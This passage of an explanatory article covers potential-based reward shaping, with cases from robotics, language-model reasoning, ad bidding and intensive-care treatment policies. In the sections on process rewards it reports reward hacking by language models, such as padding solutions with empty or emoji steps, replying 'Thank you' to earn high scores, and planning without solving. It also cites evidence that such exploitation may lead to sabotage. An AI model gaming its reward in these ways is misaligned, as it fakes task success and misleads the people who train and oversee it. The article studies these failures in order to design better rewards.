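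Müller and Kudenko also show that small steps forward can earn negative rewards. At γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.10. From 50, any improvement of less than about 0.5 earns a negative reward. When potentials are negative, small setbacks earn positive rewards.

Shaping led to more deaths early in training on the lava task, where a step into the lava earns a larger immediate reward than a step towards the goal. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps.

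| View | No added reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

With the wide view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava, but the death rate was still 56.3%. An agent loses reward when it moves next to the lava, but it gets that reward back when it steps into the lava, because the potential returns to zero. The lower potential also discourages the agent from approaching the gap.

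In a simulation these deaths use only computing time, but a bidder's early mistakes cost money. A guarantee about the best policy doesn't limit how much the bidder spends before finding it.

### Robots rewarded for progress

A robot learning to push a plug into a socket may fail for hours before it earns a reward for success. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate from camera images what fraction of a task a robot has completed. The model learned from 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people, and adapts to a new task after one demonstration.

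The obvious reward is the increase in estimated progress at each step. It already takes back credit for lost progress, so it avoids the worst fault of the plain bonus. Tan and colleagues argue that it still gives the robot the wrong goal when later rewards are discounted. If Φ is the estimated progress, the discounted total of the increases is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot therefore receives some reward for every moment it spends in a state of high progress, even if it never finishes. The potential form removes this reward by multiplying the new progress value by γ, which slightly penalizes the robot for staying where it is.

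Suppose the robot is holding the plug at the socket, with progress at 0.9. If it tries to insert the plug, it succeeds 70% of the time. Otherwise the plug falls and the episode ends with progress at 0.3. With the raw increases as reward, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.11 on average, so the robot earns more by holding still. With the potential form and γ = 0.99, holding still earns a shaping reward of −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9. Trying also earns −0.9 in shaping reward, because the potential falls to zero when the episode ends, but it has a 70% chance of earning the base reward of 1.

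Tan and colleagues saw this behaviour on real robots. In three tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with the potential form and 41.3% without it. The robots trained without it reached "good enough" states and stayed there.

They also compared their full system with training on success alone. Over ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the system with progress rewards needed 395 practice episodes instead of 560 to get most of the way to its final rate. This is what one would expect from a reward that speeds up learning without changing the goal. Over eight real-world tasks, the success rates were 95.2% and 68.0%, but this difference is harder to interpret because the two systems also used different learning algorithms.

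Potential-based shaping preserves errors in the base reward, which weakens the guarantee in this system because the robot's base reward for success comes from the same model. The model marks a task complete when it estimates progress at 0.95 or more, so a near miss that it misclassifies as a success earns the robot the full base reward. In a test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time. Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard that compares progress estimates made from the start and from the goal, and gives little weight to new estimates when the two disagree.

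*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* takes the base reward from the simulator instead, so only the shaping depends on a model's judgement. A small vision-language model picks the image closer to the goal from each pair, and a second model turns these preferences into a number for each state. The study used this number in two ways, as a potential and as a reward added directly to the reward for success.

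The potential sped up learning in all five simulated robot tasks. The direct reward helped about as much in two of them, opening a window and opening a microwave. In the other three, it interfered with learning, and the robot could settle on a worse policy.

This worked even with an inaccurate judge. In a button-pressing task, only 59.4% of the judge's preferences were correct, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. The judge also preferred the second image in about 81% of pairs, although the study showed every pair in both orders. The robot still learned faster than it did with a dense reward designed by people.

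The study also replaced the judge with one with adjustable accuracy. When every preference was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first but still learned to open the door. It eventually even did better than it did without shaping, perhaps because the wrong preferences made it explore more.

### Why adding up step scores favours more steps

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to solve mathematical problems in several written steps. They can reward only a correct final answer, or they can also score each step with a second model, called a process reward model.

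Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a score for each solution step to the reward for a correct answer. Their small language model became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions grew much longer. In one example, it opened with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The whole solution scored 146.

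The scores for the empty steps were low, between 0.12 and 0.20, but positive. If a correct answer is worth 1, ten empty steps at 0.12 earn more than a correct answer. The model can keep earning more by adding steps until it reaches the maximum length. A positive score per step is equivalent to crediting every add-to-cart, including repeats.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the failure to summing the rewards for individual steps. Their process reward model gave negative scores to wrong steps, so a language model could raise its total by avoiding steps likely to be wrong, as well as by padding. Planning steps scored well, while attempts at a solution often contained errors and scored badly, so training on the sum taught the model to plan without solving anything. Performance collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks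 had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training.

Cheng and colleagues proposed judging a solution by its worst step instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, their sum is 1.3, and another planning step at 0.9 raises it to 2.2. The minimum stays at −0.5 however many planning steps the model adds. With this change, training was stable for more than 200 training steps and the average score reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone. It took about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of rewarding correct answers alone.

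But the sum can't be the only problem, because the model learned to exploit the minimum too. At step 270 it began to give replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones. The process reward model gave these high scores because it has no information about whether anything follows the step it is scoring. Checking the final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems reduced this exploitation and raised the average to 53.3.

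Scores that can't be positive create the opposite incentive. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) from the logarithm of the probability that a trained model gives it. If every token has a probability of one half, a 20-token reply totals −13.9 and a 200-token reply totals −139, so adding up the logarithms favours short replies. The paper corrects this by subtracting the logarithm of the probability that a half-trained version of the model gives the same token, so a token earns a positive reward only if the second half of training made it more likely.

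But the sign of the scores doesn't fully determine what happens. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward for a step is log(1 − h), where h estimates the chance that the step goes wrong. This reward is never positive, yet replies did not collapse to a few words. They did collapse with the simpler reward 1 − h, which is never negative. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 43.3% with the logarithm and 13.3% without it. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that every step is right, which may be why they worked better.

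### Rewarding the change in a score

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies for padding. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets -0.6. The other, called Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these differences are added up, all the scores cancel except those at the two ends. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1, however long the solution is.

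Delta uses the cancellation behind potential-based shaping but doesn't provide the full guarantee, because the first and last scores depend on what the model writes and the theorem requires the last one to count as zero. In practice, both remedies stabilised training for models of two sizes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists them among the standard corrections for repetition and excessive length.

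The change in score from one step to the next is more informative if the score measures the chance of success instead of the correctness of a step. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) rewards each step by how much it changes the chance that another model, the "prover", would reach the right answer from there. Restating the question is correct, so a process reward model might score it highly. But if the prover's chance is 40% both before and after the restatement, the step gets no reward.

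The bonus has to be the change in the chance of success between neighbouring points in a solution. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), for comparing each point with the final result instead. Suppose a solution ends correctly and the chances of success at the start of its three parts are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. MRT's bonuses are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. If the model first writes something confusing that lowers its chance from 0.2 to 0.1 and then recovers, it earns another bonus of 0.9. With differences between neighbouring points, the model loses 0.1 for the confusion and regains it on recovery.

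Ai and colleagues estimate the chance of success by stopping the model at several points, having it answer immediately several times, and counting the correct answers. They use this estimate as the potential, but deliberately depart from the theorem by lowering γ from 1 towards 0.9 as a passage gets longer. A short passage that raises the potential from 0.6 to 0.7 receives a reward of 0.1, while a long one with the same increase receives only 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03. This is the per-step term again, used here as a penalty for length. The table shows average accuracy and length over five mathematics benchmarks.

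| Model before training | Rewarded for correct answers only | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE also gives more credit to words where the model was uncertain how to continue, so not all of the improvement comes from the potential.

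*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward individual steps using scores from a judging model, checks of intermediate results and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on either of two sets of problems. The rewards that seemed plausible for algebra also differed greatly from those that seemed plausible for logic.

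A bad step reward may also do harm beyond the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit. It cites evidence that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to behave worse in other ways, such as by committing sabotage.

### Reward functions written by machines

Language models can also write the reward function for another program. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a simulated room and asked for code that would add helpful rewards. In a revised version, the model was given the results of a short training run and warnings about common mistakes, and could rewrite its code up to three times. The table shows the success rates for four of the tasks.

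| Task | No added reward | First attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door (DoorKey, 8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal in four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped most on tasks with clear stages where the program almost never succeeds without help. In the last two tasks, every added reward lowered the average success rate, whoever wrote it.

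One of the failed functions gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as completing the task. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Revision often removed errors like this, but its benefit looks larger in the table than it is, because the first attempts were written without a list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same advice, none of six comparisons showed a reliable difference.

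As Wang and colleagues warn, even a one-time bonus can change the best route. Suppose the goal is ten steps away through an open door, and a key that the agent doesn't need is ten steps away in the other direction. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, going straight there is worth 0.90. If picking up the key earns 0.5 once, and the goal is then 20 steps away, the detour is worth 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99³⁰, or 1.19, so the agent fetches the key first. If the door were locked, every successful route would include the key, and the bonus would do much less harm.

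A plain bonus doesn't always lead to exploitation. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find reward functions for training a language model on school mathematics. One of the best functions it found gave 3 points if the model's reasoning had at least three lines, whatever they contained. A model could exploit this by adding empty lines, so the study checked 1,319 solutions from the trained model. They averaged about six lines, twice what the bonus required. Correct solutions were longer than wrong ones (6.5 lines against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic.

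Unlike Gao and colleagues' step scores, the bonus does not increase with a fourth line. About nine in ten solutions had at least three lines, so by the end of training nearly all of them earned the same 3 points, and the bonus could hardly affect which ones scored best. By the study's own account, its check would not detect subtler forms of exploitation.

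## Is keeping the optimal policy always what one wants?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for the base reward unchanged. This guarantee helps little if the bidder will never get close to that policy, and if the base reward is mistaken, it preserves a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Both situations are common in advertising.

### How long it takes to see who buys

In the stove example, B is the better audience because 3% of its clicks lead to a purchase, compared with 2% for A. After n clicks from each audience, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

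√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The true difference is as large as two standard errors when

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For purchases, this gives 4 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01², or about 1,950 clicks from each audience. For carts, with rates of 20% and 6%, it gives 4 × (0.16 + 0.0564) / 0.14², or about 45. At 200 clicks a month from each audience, collecting enough data would take almost ten months for purchases and one week for carts. With these sample sizes, a test would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many clicks in each case.

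Here the faster signal, carts, points to the worse audience, and more data makes the bidder more likely to choose it. Audience C, with 10 carts and 4 purchases per 100 clicks, beats B on both measures, so in that comparison counting carts finds the better audience sooner. The last two columns show how often a bidder would pick the worse audience after a month if it chose the one with more events and broke ties at random.

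| Choice | Clicks needed from each, by purchases | Clicks needed from each, by carts | Wrong after a month, by purchases | Wrong after a month, by carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1,950 | 45 | 26% | Almost always |
| C or B | 2,700 | 370 | 29% | 7% |

A month of purchase data is poor evidence, but it is better than chance. Cart data does much better than purchase data in the second row and much worse than chance in the first. The favourable case occurs in practice, as in the banner-ad campaigns where site visits predicted buyers better than scarce purchases did. But a shop with few sales can't easily tell which row applies to it.

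### The best reward for a limited learner

The case for giving up the guarantee has a general form. A designer can judge a program by one reward and train it on another. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the best training reward as

R* = argmax E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

Here G(R) is the program when it learns from reward R, M is its environment, and h is the record of everything that happens. U scores that record by the designer's goal, and the maximum is over all rewards the designer is willing to consider. For the stove shop, U would count sales, while R could include any amount of credit for carts. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best candidate can't do worse than that reward.

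It can do far better, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed with a simulated bird. The bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. The designer's goal is the number of worms eaten:

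- with a reward for worms only, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average
- with random moves, it ate 60.5
- with the best reward found, it ate 408.7

The first bird got stuck because it planned with a faulty model. The model treated the worm's position as depending only on what the bird could currently observe, so it predicted food where the bird had eaten before. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which kept it searching the corridors. Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping could not have done this. The bird got stuck by following the best plan under its model, and such shaping would have kept that plan optimal.

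Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment is closer to the advertiser's choice. A learner can eat worms where it finds them, or carry one around barriers to a pond and exchange it for a fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, so the best training reward depends on the learner's lifetime. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led it to eat worms. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, that reward even penalised fish, because the learner could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Learners trained on the designer's own values switched to fishing only when they had about 40,000 steps.

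A campaign that runs for two weeks may likewise end before the bidder can learn who buys. But the comparison with carts is limited, because a worm has some value to the designer, while an abandoned cart has almost none to the shop. Given enough time, the best reward also penalised the easy event.

How much a different reward can help depends on how limited the learner is. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird always see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A reward for exploring helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as letting the bird plan two more steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no other reward beat the designer's own. So an advertiser could also gain by improving the bidder, for example by letting it use carts to predict purchases.

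Finding the best reward also takes a lot of testing. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions by simulating whole lifetimes and counting the food eaten. An advertiser would have to count sales under each candidate bonus, but it turned to carts because it had too few sales. In the stove example, a $5 bonus moves all the spending from B to A, so comparing the bonus with no bonus again takes about 1,950 clicks for each.

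A platform with many advertisers could run such tests for all of them, if the results carried over from one shop to another. Sorg and colleagues found a case where a reward carried over. Their bird now lived in a grid with a dark room, where it couldn't tell two positions apart. When rewarded only for worms, it kept entering the room and ate 0.0138 worms per step. A reward that also penalised places where the bird's predictions had been poor raised the rate to 0.0895, close to the best possible 0.0903. In a second grid, where a fan blew the bird backwards, the same reward raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0782.

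The reward transferred because it made up for a weakness that the bird had in both grids. The right credit for a cart depends on how often carts lead to sales, which differs between shops and even between audiences.

### Starting with carts and switching to purchases

Many practitioners use micro-conversions only as a first stage. In the podcast episode *Micro-conversions*, Gales describes a campaign with five purchases and 15 add-to-carts a month, which together give the bidder 20 events to learn from. She would keep the add-to-carts until the campaign reaches at least 30 real conversions in 30 days and then remove them. She recommends this only for campaigns that are missing their goals, and only with events that must happen before a purchase, which rules out newsletter subscriptions.

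In the stove example, this plan never reaches its second stage. With $1,000 a month and a $5 credit per cart, the bidder buys 1,000 clicks from A, which bring 20 sales. The shop keeps waiting for the thirtieth sale, although spending the same budget on B would bring 30 in the first month. Add-to-cart meets Gales's condition because every buyer fills a cart first, but meeting the condition doesn't prevent this problem.

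Gales says that results typically don't fluctuate when she removes the micro-conversions, though a drop is possible. This is encouraging, but she removes them only after a campaign reaches 30 sales. A campaign that gets that far while counting carts is probably one where optimizing for carts reaches similar people to optimizing for purchases. Campaigns like the stove shop's would never reach 30 sales, so her observation doesn't cover them.

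A shop that switches anyway, say after three months, will have plenty of data about A and little about B. If the bidder gave up on B after 45 clicks, there is about a 25% chance (0.97⁴⁵) that none of them led to a sale. The bidder then has to buy more clicks from B to find out that B is better, because its data on A's purchase rate, though still useful, can't show this.

The switch itself may also hurt performance during the one or two conversion cycles of relearning, according to Google, which recommends bidding without a target only to advertisers who won't need large budget changes for the next four to six weeks. If the tent shop's customers take three weeks to buy, relearning lasts three to six weeks. At six sales a month, the shop would make only four to eight sales in that time, so the bidder may not have learned who buys by the end of the learning period.

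A shop could also fade the bonus out gradually. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that programs trained this way recover even from misleading advice. An advertiser using Target ROAS could lower the value of a cart in steps. But Google says that changing the scale of conversion values requires relearning, so several small steps could disrupt a campaign more than one large one.

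### When the purchase count is wrong

The second objection is that the advertiser may not want the policy that shaping preserves. So far, the base reward has been the value of credited purchases, including those that would have happened without the ad. Suppose two of the three buyers from B, who had searched for the stove by name, would have bought it anyway, but only a quarter of A's buyers would have.

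| Per 100 clicks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Credited purchases | 2 | 3 |
| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 0.5 | 2 |
| Incremental purchases | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of credited purchases | $100 | $150 |
| Value of incremental purchases | $75 | $50 |

A is now the better audience. Potential-based shaping keeps the budget on B, because B is still best for credited purchases, while the plain $5 bonus moves it to A. The plain bonus is right only by luck, since it would also choose A if every purchase were incremental, when B would be better. Neither audience brings in enough to cover its ads in this example, because 100 clicks cost $100.

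Sales value also differs from profit. If a stove costs the shop $30 to buy and ship, a sale leaves $20 in profit, and a returned stove leaves nothing or a loss. An advertiser can correct for these flaws by reporting profit instead of revenue and adjusting for returns, provided the corrections reach the bidder in time.

The platform's attribution rules determine which purchases count. By default, Meta credits the last ad a person clicked within seven days before buying or, without a click, the last one they viewed within a day, according to Logical Position's *Beyond Last Click*. Meta changed part of these rules in 2026. In an example from TheOptimizer's *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*, someone shares an ad and buys the product on day five. Meta used to credit that purchase to the ad but no longer does, because a share now counts for only one day. The customer's behaviour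 and the shop's income are unchanged, but the base reward is different, so the best policy may be too.

### Paying for the purchases an ad causes

The direct remedy is to change the base reward to incremental purchases. Advertisers can measure these purchases with a randomised holdout, which withholds the ad from some people. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that the result doesn't depend on which channel gets credit for a sale, but that advertisers won't run such an experiment for every campaign or audience.

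TikTok uses occasional experiments to correct its daily figures. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, study the ads TikTok buys to attract new users. They define the cannibalisation rate as

C = 1 − (incremental new users / credited new users)

If we count purchases instead of new users in the stove example, C is 25% for A and 67% for B. Li and colleagues trained a simple model on past experiments to predict the incremental number for each advertising channel and day, from data such as the season and the amount of advertising. They then divided the estimated excess among campaigns, devices and placements. After TikTok used the corrected figures to change its budgets, the measured cannibalisation rate fell by about 15 percentage points, although other things may also have changed over the same period.

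The corrections for single campaigns, which a bidder needs when choosing between A and B, are less reliable than those for whole channels. Li and colleagues describe the campaign-level corrections as operational allocations, not as separate measurements of what each campaign caused.

Meta offers a version of this in its bidder. Since April 2025, advertisers have been able to choose incremental attribution, which relies on holdout tests and machine learning, according to WorkMagic's *Incremental Attribution on Meta*. Logical Position says the campaign then optimises for conversions that Meta judges would not have happened without the ad. The base reward is then a model's prediction, so any errors in the model become part of the goal.

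Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward*, treat the problem as a decision process from the start. Each episode is one internet user, to whom the advertiser can show an ad in up to H rounds. The state is ℓ, the number of rounds since the user last saw the ad. The expected immediate gain from a bid b is

F(b) × [β(ℓ) · v − p(b)]

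where F(b) is the chance of winning, β(ℓ) is the number of additional purchases the ad causes on average, v is the value of a purchase, and p(b) is the expected payment if the bid wins. Suppose an ad adds 0.03 purchases if the user hasn't seen it for a while, but only 0.005 right after the last one. For a $50 stove, the first is worth $1.50 and the second $0.25. Because winning now also lowers the value of the next ad, the bidder has to plan ahead.

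Learning β is difficult because a purchase may come long after an ad and result from several ads together. Badanidiyuru and colleagues assume that an ad's effect fades at a steady rate, and they estimate the effects from when purchases occur. They prove that their algorithm's total shortfall compared with the best policy grows no faster than H²√T for T users, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per user therefore halves when the number of users quadruples.

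This result is theoretical, and the model omits people who would buy without seeing any ads, because its purchase rate is just the sum of the effects of the ads shown. The model can be used to distinguish a useful ad from a redundant one, but the buyers in B who would have bought anyway would still make the ads look effective.

A shop can correct its base reward without adjusting potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy for any base reward. A plain bonus has to be adjusted when the base reward changes. In the original example, where every credited purchase counts, a $2 cart bonus leaves B ahead as long as a stove is worth $50. If the shop reports its $20 profit instead, which is more accurate, the bonus threshold for putting A ahead falls from $3.57 to $1.43, and the same $2 bonus makes the bidder choose A, the worse option.

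### When nobody can write down the right reward

Unlike an advertiser who knows roughly how to correct its purchase count, some designers know only that their reward is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, the program considers several goals that could explain the stated reward and acts cautiously. On this view, a program shouldn't always follow the optimal policy for the stated reward, which is the policy that shaping preserves.

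Medicine has a similar problem. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained programs to recommend intensive care treatment for sepsis, breathing failure and kidney failure. The usual base reward is whether the patient survives. Xu and colleagues argue that policy invariance is useful only if survival already defines good care. They say it doesn't, because the quality of recovery and the harm from aggressive treatment also matter. They also object that survival is a noisy signal, since a strong patient may survive poor treatment. This objection is separate, because more data would reduce the noise but survival would still leave out recovery quality and treatment harm.

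They therefore removed survival from the reward and used

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Here Φ measures how close the patient's condition is to normal, giving less weight to old measurements and declining over time. C(a) is a penalty for more intensive treatment, and λ sets its weight. Language models wrote the code for Φ and helped choose the measurements, using data that included each one's correlation with mortality. Xu and colleagues also used survival to choose among the candidate rewards.

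This is the formula for potential-based shaping, but here its purpose is to change which policy is best. If Φ were zero at the end of the stay, as the theorem requires, the health terms would add up to the same total for every policy. Only the cost of treatment would differ, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. The reward can favour good care only because Φ isn't zero at the end, which makes the patient's final condition count. In ordinary shaping, a nonzero end term breaks the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

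Xu and colleagues compared policies using past patient records, giving more weight to cases in which the doctors had acted as the policy would. For sepsis, the policy trained with potentials written by GPT-4 scored −12.4, and the one trained on survival alone scored −45.3. For breathing failure the scores were −19.0 and −31.1, and for kidney failure they were almost equal. But these scores are sums of rewards that another language model wrote, and don't measure patients' outcomes. The doctors' treatment scored lowest for all three conditions, which may reflect the scoring as much as the doctors. No patient has been treated using these policies. An advertiser who doubts its base reward can withhold an ad from a random group of people and count the sales, but trying these policies on patients would raise serious ethical problems.
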